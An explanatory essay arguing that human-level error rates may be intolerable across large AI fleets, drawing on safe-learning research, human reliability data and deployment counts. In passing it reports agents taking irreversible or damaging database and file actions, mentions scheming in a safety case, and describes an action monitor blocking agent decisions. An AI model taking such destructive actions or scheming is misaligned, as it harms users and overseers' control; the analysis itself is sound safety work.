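# Human-Level Error Rates Multiplied Across Many AI Actions and Long Deployments

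## The argument and the terms it uses

The harm an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes through mistakes depends on both its error rate and the number of decisions it makes. Comparing its error rate with a competent professional's is a natural way to judge whether it is safe enough to drive, diagnose or write code, but that comparison leaves out the number of decisions. One system can run as thousands of copies at once, day and night, for years. An error rate that people accept in one worker may therefore be unacceptable in a system that makes millions of decisions.

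The argument applies to chatbots, driverless cars and software that edits a company's databases. It is especially clear in research on AI systems that learn from a human mentor, because the mathematical guarantees in that research are for human-level performance.

### An agent that asks for help

An agent is an AI system that takes actions itself, through software tools or machines, over many steps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings but has a mentor, a supervisor it can ask what to do. At each step, if the agent has already met a similar situation, it acts on what it learned then. If not, it asks, and the mentor shows which action they would take. The agent remembers the answer, so it asks less often over time. The paper's examples are a doctor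 who oversees AI surgeons and steps in when a case turns tricky, and a backup driver in an autonomous vehicle.

Other designs differ in how the agent decides to ask. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) made the agent plan cautiously. Their agent is a mathematical idealization, practical only in very simple settings. It keeps many candidate models of the world and judges each plan by the worst result that the more probable models predict. It defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do clearly better, or when every available plan might end as badly as possible. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar effect from rewards. Their agent comes to expect high rewards but still allows for a huge loss it has never seen, so unfamiliar plans seem too risky to it. When the reward it predicts falls below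 a threshold, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random moments, less and less often, which lets the agent learn good strategies it would not have risked alone.

None of these designs requires the mentor to watch everything. Ebtekar and Cohen need mentors to know a safe action when control passes to them, but not to recognize every dangerous action the agent could take. This is much easier than constant monitoring, and a person could plausibly do it.

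"No worse than the mentor" looks like a natural safety standard for such an agent, partly because the more ambitious target is dangerous. To find the best possible behaviour in an unknown world, an agent has to try unfamiliar actions, and some of them can't be undone. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can only learn which is which by trying them. Because of this danger, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proposed replacing eventual optimality with performance at least as good as the mentor's, without requiring the mentor to be an expert.

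Writing down everything the agent must avoid doesn't work either because, as Cohen and Hutter point out, nobody can list all the bad outcomes in a sufficiently complex environment. A mentor provides a standard that nobody has to spell out. Hospitals already trust doctors, and licensing offices already trust drivers, so it also seems fair to hold a machine to the same standard as them.

The safety guarantees in these results assume safe mentors, though. Cohen and Hutter's agent probably avoids a given catastrophe if "we trust the mentor not to cause this catastrophe", and Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee likewise requires mentors who never cause the bad event. Real doctors and drivers do cause bad events, though rarely. An agent that merely matches them would cause bad events just as rarely, and how reassuring that is depends on how often the agent acts.

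### Errors, harms and exposure

A decision is one choice or action that can be right or wrong. It could be a prescription, a lane change or a database command, so any count of decisions needs a stated unit. The error rate, p, is the probability that one decision goes wrong. Exposure, n, is the number of decisions made over a stated period by one person, one agent or a fleet, which is all the running copies of one AI system.

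Most errors hurt nobody. An error is harmful if nobody catches or undoes it before it does damage, and how many errors become harmful depends heavily on the environment. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reports how often dangerous attempts by AI agents did damage on nine database systems. In one of the two conditions it compares, none of the 246 dangerous attempts on Cassandra did damage, while 55 of the 155 on Valkey did. A single error rate for AI agents working on databases would hide that difference.

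An agent's environment can help it recover from mistakes it doesn't notice. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that software-engineering agents overlooked their mistake in 76 percent of cases but still solved the task 72 percent of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed what they had missed. Agents that operate a computer the way a person does usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19 percent of tasks, because their environment gave them less help in finding and confirming a fix. The study also found that some runs counted as successes included an irreversible action that no error message flagged, so a success rate can make a system look safer than it is.

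Several things can stop an error before it causes harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between people and their AI agents, examines whether anyone notices the error in time, whether the action can still be stopped, whether the attempt to stop it works, and whether the people affected can reverse the result or get redress. In 152 of its 695 cases, the error went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or other people. Some agents completed consequential actions faster than anyone could reasonably react.

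All of this also holds for people. In the discussion beneath the online essay *Humans are very reliable agents*, one commenter objects that drivers make many decisions per mile and that the next decision easily corrects most of the wrong ones. Another adds that institutions catch much of what individuals get wrong. A fair comparison therefore counts only harmful errors on both sides. Comparing a driver's fatal crashes with every error an AI system makes would greatly understate the AI's relative reliability, and the reverse comparison would overstate it just as much. In the argument below, p is the rate of harmful errors.

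A catastrophe is harm that cannot be repaired, even if it happens only once. This definition comes from *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), which uses the word for "any kind of irreparable harm". Examples include a serious medical error and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The harm can be of any scale, which may surprise readers who know the word from debates about human extinction.

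### The four premises

1. The AI system makes harmful errors as often per decision as a competent human does.
2. It makes far more decisions than any human.
3. The harms add up or, where the harm is a catastrophe, one of them is enough.
4. People came to tolerate that error rate at human exposure.

Conclusion: the same error rate may be intolerable in the AI system.

Premise 1 is the generous assumption that the AI system achieves roughly what the mentor standard would deliver if everything went well with a human mentor. It leaves open whether present systems are that good.

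Premise 2 is a claim about deployment, and developers make versions of it too. Anthropic notes in its published guidance for its Claude models that Claude talks with a large number of people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one individual doing the same. Anthropic is writing about opinions, but the same reasoning applies to mistakes, provided that the copies are making separate decisions.

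Premise 3 covers both harms that people can repair or compensate for and catastrophes. For the first kind, the natural measure is the expected number of harms, which grows in proportion to exposure. For catastrophes, it is the chance of getting through the whole period without one. Plaut and colleagues score their agent this way, multiplying together its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, given that none has happened so far. Every step with any risk lowers the product, and later good behaviour can't raise it.

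Premise 4 is the most contestable of the four, because it is a claim about what people were accepting when they accepted human error. People saw the harms that surgeons and lorry drivers actually caused, in a world where each of them gets tired, goes home and eventually retires, and on the whole found those harms bearable. Nobody approved an error rate per decision. If people accepted the total harm, a large rise in exposure reopens the question of whether it is acceptable. If they instead accepted each decision as a small risk worth taking for the operation or the delivery, multiplying the decisions changes much less. The argument depends on something like the first reading being at least partly right.

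The mentor standard does not settle this, because Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's record with what the mentor's policy would have achieved on the same sequence of situations. For an agent that runs for years in thousands of copies, that means a comparison with an imaginary mentor who makes every decision the copies make. No such person has ever existed, so nobody has had to decide whether to tolerate one.

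The conclusion says "may" because the premises do not fix how much harm is too much.

### One career and one fleet

In an example with invented numbers, a worker makes 200 decisions a day, 220 days a year, for 40 years, or 1.76 million decisions in total. One decision in ten million is a harmful error. If each decision carries the same risk independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful error in the worker's career is about 16 percent. Roughly five in six such workers would retire without causing one, and an employer would be very happy with them. This error rate is not absurdly low for a human activity. *Humans are very reliable agents* estimates, very roughly, one accidental death for every 20 million rounds of ammunition fired in the United States.

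A fleet of AI agents with the same error rate, making 100 million decisions a day, would cause about ten harmful errors a day, or some 3,650 a year. Every 25 minutes, it would make as many decisions as the worker makes in an entire career.

If each of those errors were a catastrophe, the fleet would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through a day without one, even though its error rate per decision would be the same as the human worker's. Engineers would have to make that rate about 830,000 times lower to bring the fleet's chance of at least one harmful error over 40 years down to the worker's 16 percent.

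The argument about scale concerns only honest mistakes, so it would hold even if AI agents never schemed, meaning that they never covertly pursued aims of their own. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, can treat honest mistakes as a separate category. The safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) allows a probability of 1 in 20,000 for harms that involve no human malice, split equally between mistakes and scheming.

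Premise 1 makes the system as competent as people, and the problem would remain even if it were much more competent. A fleet with a tenth of the invented worker's error rate would still cause one harmful error a day.

The two strongest objections are consistent with all of this arithmetic. The first is that benefits scale too. The same fleet also makes nearly 100 million decisions a day without a harmful error, many of them presumably useful, and Anthropic insists that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe. The second is that AI decisions may replace human ones. Half a million workers making 200 decisions a day each would cause the same ten harmful errors every working day, so a fleet that only took over their work would add none.

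## What counts as a human-level error rate

Premise 1 depends on a human rate of harmful errors, but there is no single measured rate, because people who study human error count different things. Some count slips, such as a misread dial or a skipped step. Others count finished pieces of work that turn out wrong, which is also how developers usually score AI models. Still others use accident statistics to count disasters. A careful person might slip once in a thousand steps and cause a death once in ten billion decisions, and a company could call its product "human-level" for matching either figure.

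### Slips in routine work

Human reliability analysis is the branch of safety engineering that estimates how often people get a task wrong, mostly in hazardous industries. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, compiled tables of human error probabilities, each of them the chance that a person makes a particular error on one attempt. Engineers call their method THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. These are some of the values for ordinary working conditions in their 1980 draft:

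| Routine task | Chance of error | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a digital display | 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.005 |
| Reading an analog meter | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Reading a value off a graph | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.05 |
| Finding an error in someone else's work, with a checklist or written procedure | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Noticing a wrongly set valve on the first daily walk-round, without a checklist | 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.99 |

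So a competent person's error rate on one routine task can be 900 times the rate on another, with no emergency involved.

Few of these numbers come from watching people run reactors, because hardly anyone had recorded error probabilities there. Swain and Guttmann drew on chemical plants, weapons assembly, other military work and university experiments, and adjusted the results using their judgement. For the analog meter, they started with an experiment where British naval petty officers read standard power meters from 30 inches away. In 60 of 2,520 readings, they were off by more than one digit, a rate of 0.024. Operators rarely need that much precision, and another study suggested that tolerating one more digit of error would cut the rate about tenfold, to 0.0024. Swain and Guttmann settled on 0.003 to allow for people who stand further away. In a stricter experiment, where any wrong digit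 counted as an error, the rate was 0.05, and much of the difference between that and 0.003 comes from how an error is defined.

Swain and Guttmann expected some of their estimates to be inaccurate and tried to err on the pessimistic side. They gave no figure for errors of judgement because they had too little data. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants a human baseline for AI agents, since deciding whether to approve a refund or delete a database is largely a matter of judgement.

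A later method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), covers more kinds of work by starting from broad types of task. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) describes nine types, each with a nominal error probability, and 38 conditions that make errors more likely. The analyst picks a type, such as a familiar and highly practised task that comes up several times an hour, and then raises its nominal value according to how far each condition applies, so even one worker on one task has a range of human-level error rates. Unfamiliarity can multiply the chance of error by up to about 17, time pressure by up to about 11 and boredom by up to about 1.4. Bell and Williams also propose a factor of 2.4 between the most reliable time of day, around four in the afternoon, and the least reliable, around three in the morning.

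The evidence behind the multipliers is uneven. Bell and Williams reviewed about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable data. They judged 32 of the 38 conditions fit for purpose, but in some cases only because they found no new evidence against them, and Williams had devised the method under review. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has noted more generally that the available methods rest on different assumptions and often produce different results. The figures can support a rough estimate, such as that people misread displays roughly once in several hundred attempts, but not a claim that an AI system is 20 percent better or worse than a person.

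Swain and Guttmann's error rates are also much too high to serve as rates of harm, because each is the chance of making the error at all, whether or not anyone corrects it. In their example, a driver has a 1 in 100 chance of trying to put a key in upside down. Someone who starts a car three times a day will do this about once a month, and will correct it every time. Human error rates from incident reports have the opposite limitation, because they already include the effect of colleagues and checks.

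The error rate of finished work depends on the number of steps and on how many errors are caught. If a job has ten steps and each goes wrong independently with probability 0.003, about 3 percent of finished jobs will contain an error. A checker who misses one error in ten would reduce this to 0.3 percent. Swain and Guttmann assume that people who check the same work tend to miss the same things, and their formula gives a second checker a 55 percent chance of missing an error the first one missed. About 1 job in 600 would still contain an error after both checks, compared with 1 in 3,300 if the two checkers were independent.

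### One death in ten billion decisions

Alyssa Vance, who had worked on AI for the McDonald's drive-through, wrote *Humans are very reliable agents* in 2022 partly to explain why driverless cars lagged so far behind image and text models. The United States had about one traffic death per 100 million miles. She assumed that a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, which gives one fatal error in ten billion decisions. For flying, she started from about 40 million commercial flights a year before the pandemic and a handful of fatal crashes. If the pilot has 100 chances to crash on each flight, that is around one fatal error per billion chances. (Her percentages for both have one nine too many, so the ratios are the figures to use.)

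She made similar estimates for other work. Cosmetic surgery on healthy patients kills about 1 in 300,000, so if a surgeon has 200 chances to kill the patient in each operation, the error rate is 1 in 60 million per chance. She estimated that McDonald's staff shout racial slurs at 1 in 2.5 billion customers, guessing that a tenth of such incidents reach the news.

Vance called these numbers rough. The weakest is the number of decisions per mile, which nobody has counted, whereas deaths per mile are recorded. If drivers make 1,000 decisions per mile, the rate becomes one death per 100 billion decisions, but the number of deaths doesn't change.

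Even so, the figures are very far from those in the nuclear tables. If drivers slipped as often as operators misread a digital display, they would slip once every ten miles, and only one slip in ten million would kill anyone. The replies under Vance's post partly explain why so few would.

One explanation, raised as an objection by the commenter ArthurB, is that the next decision corrects most bad ones, so few are matters of life and death. The objection is right. If only one decision in a thousand could kill, the human error rate per critical decision rises to one in ten million. Another commenter recalled reading, without saying where, that pilots make an error about every six minutes but have time to notice and fix it. If that is even roughly true, pilots rarely crash because they correct their errors, not because they make unusually few.

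Other replies give some of the credit to engineers. RedMan points out that road and vehicle designers have spent a century making crashes rarer and less damaging. romeostevensit mentions tests in which people steered more precisely with a joystick than with a wheel but crashed more, because the joystick made it easier to give an extreme input by accident. Cockpits have presumably benefited a good deal from the same kind of work. dadadarren argues that everyday jobs have evolved around the mistakes humans tend to make, so putting an AI into an unchanged job could cause trouble even if it makes no more mistakes than a person. Designs that tolerate human slips, such as a steering wheel that allows for a small wobble of the hands, may not tolerate an AI's mistakes.

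Human reliability can be real even if it depends on training and procedures. JBlack replies to a similar point about surgery that people are still the more reliable choice if AI systems can't use those aids. But premise 1 requires an AI system to have a human rate of harmful errors, and a system with a human rate of slips may not have one.

The human error rate also depends on which humans are counted. ArthurB complains that the road figures include drivers who are drunk, tired or texting, and says the right standard is a rested, attentive driver. Douglas_Knight answers that the mean is the right standard if machines replace everyone, although a robotaxi probably replaces a sober taxi driver. Both have a point, because Premise 1 refers to a competent human, but society lives with the deaths caused by all drivers. The choice between these standards probably matters less than the choice of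 what counts as a decision, which can change the rate by a factor of a thousand. With invented numbers, if impaired drivers did a tenth of the driving and caused half the deaths, everyone else's death rate would still be more than half the average.

Vance put human drivers about five orders of magnitude ahead of a very good deep learning model, but her figures used different units, individual outputs for the model and deaths for the drivers. Ivan Vendrov objected that classification accuracy isn't comparable with accuracy at avoiding catastrophe, which people achieve largely through caution, such as slowing down when they see something they don't understand. He guessed that an image classifier could become far more reliable if it could answer "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2 percent of handwritten digits. Another commenter doubted that this would work on harder tasks without a lot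 of engineering.

The error rate p is therefore meaningful only once we define a single decision and specify whether p counts errors before or after correction. The exposure n must use the same unit. For the hypothetical fleet that makes 100 million decisions a day, using the display-reading rate as p would give 100,000 harmful errors a day, while using Vance's rate for drivers would give one every hundred days. Both are human error rates, but the display-reading rate counts slips that someone may still correct, and Vance's rate is usable only if the fleet's decisions resemble the ones Vance imagined drivers making.

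### Average accuracy and severe errors in AI agents

Developers usually report the share of tasks an agent completes correctly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure what that share leaves out. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In the other, τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline customer-service clerk who can issue refunds and change bookings.

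Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found faults in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. Agents scored much better on the remaining tasks, so part of their apparent error rate presumably came from faults in the tasks.

The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made some of the agents' tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were. From the results they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

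- **Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same outcome, by similar steps and at similar cost, each time.
- **Robustness** is how much of its accuracy survives faults, changed formats and rewording.
- **Predictability** is how well its stated confidence matches its success.
- **Safety** is how often it breaks the rules of the task and how serious the breaches are.

Agents with the same average accuracy can score very differently on the metric for consistent outcomes. Each task scores (2q − 1)², where q is the share of attempts that succeed, and the metric is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 60 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds 60 percent of the time on every task scores 0.04. Both are 60 percent accurate, but an employer could keep the consistent agent away from the tasks it fails.

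Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a request was rephrased. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Safety improved more, with recent models breaking the rules much less often. Most breaches were of low or moderate severity, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common. These results cover models up to the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A language model judged the breaches, which adds some error.

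None of the twelve metrics is a rate of harmful errors per decision. Reliability engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet apply this definition to AI agents, because an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, may face almost any request, and works amid software and data that keep changing. In aviation, such questions are settled well enough for the industry to aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Vance's figure for flying is also one in a billion, but it counts chances for error instead of flight hours. At 100 chances per flight and, say, two hours in the air, it comes to one fatal crash per 20 million flight hours.

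Severe errors are especially easy to miss in an average. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score for this reason, since an agent could behave safely 99 percent of the time and do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 percent. Their separate safety score still has a mild version of the problem. They multiply the share of tasks with a breach by the average severity of the breaches, then subtract the result from 1. A low-severity breach counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1, so an agent with minor breaches in 4 percent of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent with severe breaches in 1 percent. Because no breach can count for more than four minor ones, this would be a poor way to score catastrophes, though it may be tolerable for airline refunds.

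An agent that matches a person's average accuracy may not match their rate of severe errors. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that are both 80 percent accurate. One sometimes misnames a folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. If a human clerk made the same errors as the first agent, an accuracy test would show the second agent performing at human level. Testing for severe errors is much harder because they are rare. A set of 26 airline tasks has almost no chance of revealing an error that happens once in a million conversations.

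The number of errors that become severe also depends on the agent's job. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. Its accuracy is the same in both jobs, but fewer of its errors cause harm when it is an assistant, because a person reviews the work before it takes effect.

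## How many decisions a person makes and how many an AI system makes

Counts from 2025 and 2026 support Premise 2, that an AI system makes far more decisions than any human. The size of the gap depends on what counts as a decision and on whether the comparison is with one worker or with everyone who does the same job.

### Decisions in a working life

Writers on human decision-making often claim that an adult makes 35,000 decisions a day. They usually credit unnamed researchers, and there seems to be no study behind the figure that defined a decision and then counted. Over 16 waking hours, that is one decision every 1.6 seconds, which is plausible only if trivial movements such as crossing one's legs count as decisions. Using the figure would also distort the comparison with AI. The hypothetical worker who makes 200 decisions a day makes 1.76 million in a career. At 35,000 a day, the total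 would be 308 million, and the ratio of any AI fleet's decisions to the worker's would be 175 times smaller.

Researchers who count decisions can get very different totals. Wansink and Sobal (2007), in *Mindless Eating*, asked people how many decisions about food and drink they made in a day, and the average answer was about 14. When they asked about each meal and snack separately (when, what, how much, where and with whom), the answers added up to about 227. Cornell University later found that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but it's easy to believe that splitting the question into parts raises the count.

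Hours are easier to measure. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, put the expected length of a working life in the EU at 37.2 years in 2024 and the average working week at about 36 hours. At 45 working weeks a year, that comes to roughly 60,000 hours. According to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Americans work about 1,800 hours a year, or 72,000 hours over 40 years. The invented worker's 220 eight-hour days a year add up to 8,800 days, or 70,400 hours, over a career, which is fairly high by real standards.

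In some occupations, it is reasonably clear what counts as one decision. In a 2018 survey by the Physicians Foundation, a nonprofit, American doctors reported seeing about 20 patients a day. At that rate, a doctor who works 220 days a year for 35 years will hold about 154,000 consultations.

Radiologists get through more cases. *Workload of Radiologists in the United States in 2006–2007* (Bhargavan et al., 2009) found that a full-time radiologist handled about 14,900 procedures a year, or a little over half a million in 35 years. The total is far higher if we count images instead of finished reads. *The Effects of Changes in Utilization and Technological Advancements of Cross-Sectional Imaging on Radiologist Workload* (McDonald et al., 2015) studied CT and MRI scans at one large American institution and calculated that a radiologist there had to interpret an image every three or four seconds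 to keep up. At that rate, a 35-year career of only such scans would involve around 60 million images.

The finished read is a better unit than the single image for the argument about AI, because harm to patients usually comes from a wrong report, and a radiologist who misjudges one image may well correct the mistake on the next.

### Limits on human hours

These totals can't grow much, because rules limit how long people in dangerous jobs may work. These are the main American limits:

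| Worker | Longest stretch | Limit over a longer period |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver carrying goods | 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour window, after 10 hours off | 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 in 8 |
| Airline pilot in a two-pilot crew | 8 or 9 hours of flying, depending on the starting time | 100 hours of flying in 28 days and 1,000 in 365 |
| Doctor in training | 24 hours, plus up to 4 for handing over patients and for teaching | 80 hours a week, averaged over 4 weeks |

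The first two are federal regulations, and the third comes from the body that accredits training programmes. European rules are stricter for doctors, limiting them to an average of 48 hours a week, although some countries let individuals opt out.

A pilot who flew the legal maximum every year from the age of 25 to 65 would spend 40,000 hours in the air. A single software agent running without a break would pass that in less than five years.

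The limits exist mainly because tired people make more mistakes. Landrigan and colleagues (2004) measured how many more in a randomized trial at a Boston hospital, *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units*. Interns, doctors in their first year of training, worked one of two schedules in two intensive care units. The traditional schedule included regular shifts of 24 hours or more. The other schedule eliminated these shifts by dividing the work of three interns among four. Physicians followed the interns and recorded their errors, and reviewers who didn't know which schedule an intern was on judged each incident.

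The trial covered 2,203 patient-days, each being one day spent by one patient in the unit. Interns on the traditional schedule made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, 36 percent more than the 100.1 on the shorter schedule. A serious error is one that hurt a patient or easily could have. Serious errors that nobody caught before they reached the patient were 57 percent more common on the traditional schedule, and serious diagnostic errors were more than five times as common, at 18.6 per 1,000 patient-days against 3.3.

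The trial covered one hospital, the physicians who followed the interns knew which schedule was in force, and the trial was too small to settle whether long shifts injured more patients. A later trial by some of the same researchers tested a similar change in six children's intensive care units and found the opposite. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan and colleagues, 2020) reports that doctors on the schedule without long shifts made more serious errors (97.1 per 1,000 patient-days against 79.0). Those doctors also looked after more patients each, about nine instead of seven, and once the researchers adjusted for that, the shorter schedule was no longer associated with more errors. Tiredness probably raises the error rate, but a hospital can lose the benefit of rest by giving each rested doctor more work.

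Tiredness also forces people to stop, and this effect matters more here. Someone who has been awake for 30 hours will eventually go home whatever the rules are, so the need for sleep limits how many decisions, good or bad, one person can make.

An AI agent does not get tired, and its working hours are not limited as a person's are. It has no equivalent of the bad hour at three in the morning that Bell and Williams propose for human workers, but its longer hours add more errors than its lack of tiredness removes. If the first trial is a fair guide, resting the interns cut their serious errors by about a quarter. An agent that runs all year works 8,760 hours, about five times as many as the invented worker. If it worked at the same pace and made a quarter fewer errors per decision, it would still make nearly four times as many errors in a year. The comparison is rough because most office workers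 are less tired than interns in intensive care after a sleepless night.

### What AI systems do in a day

The largest public counts are of chatbot messages. The October 2025 analysis *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by the nonprofit Epoch AI, put ChatGPT at about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, so the number of messages has probably grown since June 2025.

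Dividing ChatGPT's 2.6 billion daily messages by the 154,000 consultations in a doctor's career gives about 17,000 medical careers a day. But a consultation involves many questions and answers, and if each consultation took 20 exchanges, the figure would fall to around 850. Most ChatGPT messages also have much less at stake than a visit to the doctor, so the number of messages is a poor guide to how many chances the system has to do serious harm.

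A company that uses agents for one narrow job can give a clearer count. Abnormal AI's *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* describes the email security company's agents, which examine and classify emails. They completed an average of 77,800 investigations a day over 30 days in autumn 2026. Each investigation ends in a verdict on a case, much as a radiologist's read does. At that pace, the agents complete as many cases in a week as a radiologist does in a career.

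The system does fewer investigations than it returns results, because when many people receive the same email, it investigates once and gives each of them the answer. Over 60 days, it answered about 1.04 million further requests by reusing finished investigations. A wrong verdict on a widely sent email is one bad decision if we count investigations, but it could leave hundreds of people exposed to the same fraud.

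The best figures on agents that do open-ended work come from Anthropic. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published by Reuters in September 2026, reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic counted more than a billion agent decisions that month. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that an automated monitor checks every action an agent takes before it runs, and that the billion decisions are the ones Anthropic analysed in this way. One decision is therefore something like running a command or changing a file, and a single piece of research may take hundreds of them.

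The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. At that rate, the invented worker would have a decision blocked about once every 13 months, and an employer would hardly notice. Anthropic's agents had nearly 700 decisions blocked every day. These counts don't measure harmful errors, because the monitor may stop harmless actions and let harmful ones through.

Some of these agents work in short stretches rather than for months without a pause. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before handing back to its user. In January 2026, only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, although that duration had nearly doubled since the previous October. Anthropic also found that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours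 a week with it. An agent that waits for a person's next instruction stops when the person does, but a fleet can still run day and night because some of its users or automated jobs are always active.

### Converting a fleet into working lives

Anthropic's figures allow two separate conversions, one through hours and one through decisions.

With 30,000 agents running at any one time, the fleet works 30,000 × 24 = 720,000 hours a day. The hypothetical worker's career lasts 70,400 hours, so the fleet works the equivalent of about ten careers a day, or one every two hours and 20 minutes.

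The fleet's billion decisions over the 31 days of August average about 32 million a day. The hypothetical worker makes 1.76 million in a career, so the fleet makes about 18 careers' worth of decisions each day.

The two results are close, but this is partly luck, because the worker's 200 decisions a day are made up. If a human decision were as small as one command or one edit, an office worker might make one a minute, or 480 a day, and the fleet would make about eight careers' worth a day. The estimate based on hours is also uncertain. It may be too high because some of the 30,000 agents are waiting for a test to finish, or too low because an agent does in an hour what takes a person a day. Five to 50 careers' worth a day seems a fair range for this fleet.

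The same figures show where the fleet's lead comes from. At August's pace, it would make nearly 12 billion decisions a year, about 270,000 times as many as the invented worker's 44,000. Three factors multiply to give that number:

- There are 30,000 agents running instead of one worker.
- They run for about five times as many hours in a year.
- Each makes about 45 decisions an hour, compared with the worker's 25.

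The number of copies accounts for almost all of the gap between the AI system and a single worker. Working around the clock multiplies the number of decisions by five, and speed, at least in this count, multiplies it by less than two. A rule limiting agents to a human working week would barely change the comparison, because the company could still run tens of thousands of copies.

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts from tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. It based this figure on two calculations, one using OpenAI's stock of chips and the other using its message counts.

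The harder step for Epoch AI was deciding how many tokens make up a person's working day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens over eight hours, which would mean OpenAI could run about 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person one hour, so an eight-hour day would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens. That gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

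| Starting figure | Conversion | Working lives a day |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30,000 agents | 720,000 hours ÷ 70,400 hours per career | about 10 |
| Anthropic's billion decisions in August | 32 million a day ÷ 1.76 million per career | about 18 |
| 7 million possible digital workers at OpenAI | 7 million working days ÷ 8,800 per career | about 800 (from 45 to 34,000) |

The last row is much less certain than the others, and the top of its interval is 750 times the bottom. It describes work that OpenAI had the hardware to do in late 2025, on tasks its models could already manage. Epoch AI also mentions an older method, which divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's and gives only about 100,000 workers, or around 11 working lives a day. In every one of these estimates, a single company's AI does at least several human careers' worth of work a day, so Premise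 2 holds even under the pessimistic assumptions.

### One fleet and a whole profession

A fleet's workload can also be compared with that of a whole profession. Anthropic's 30,000 agents work about 5 million hours a week, as much as 126,000 people working 40 hours each. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 1.9 million software developers and testers in the United States, so the fleet works about 7 percent as many hours as they do. A system with 270,000 times one worker's exposure can still have much less exposure than the profession.

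The comparison depends on the size of the profession. In the same 2025 analysis, Epoch AI guessed that the leading AI laboratories together employed on the order of 10,000 people. Anthropic's internal agents alone work about 12 times as many hours as a workforce of that size would. By contrast, people still drive far more miles than robotaxis do.

This matters for premise 4, which concerns the amount of error people have come to tolerate. If they judge each worker's record separately, the fleet's total error is far beyond anything they have experienced. But the public also lives with the combined errors of all programmers or all doctors, and many fleets don't yet come close to that total. Comparing a fleet with a profession doesn't show whether the fleet's decisions replace human ones or add to them.

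Fleets may soon be larger than professions. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, convert this into hours. An agent that runs all 168 hours of the week works as many hours as about four full-time employees, so the whole population would match roughly 140 to 700 million employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, so the agents could work between 1.4 and seven times as many hours as all of them together. With a cheaper and more efficient model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents and match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers, more than the number of people employed worldwide.

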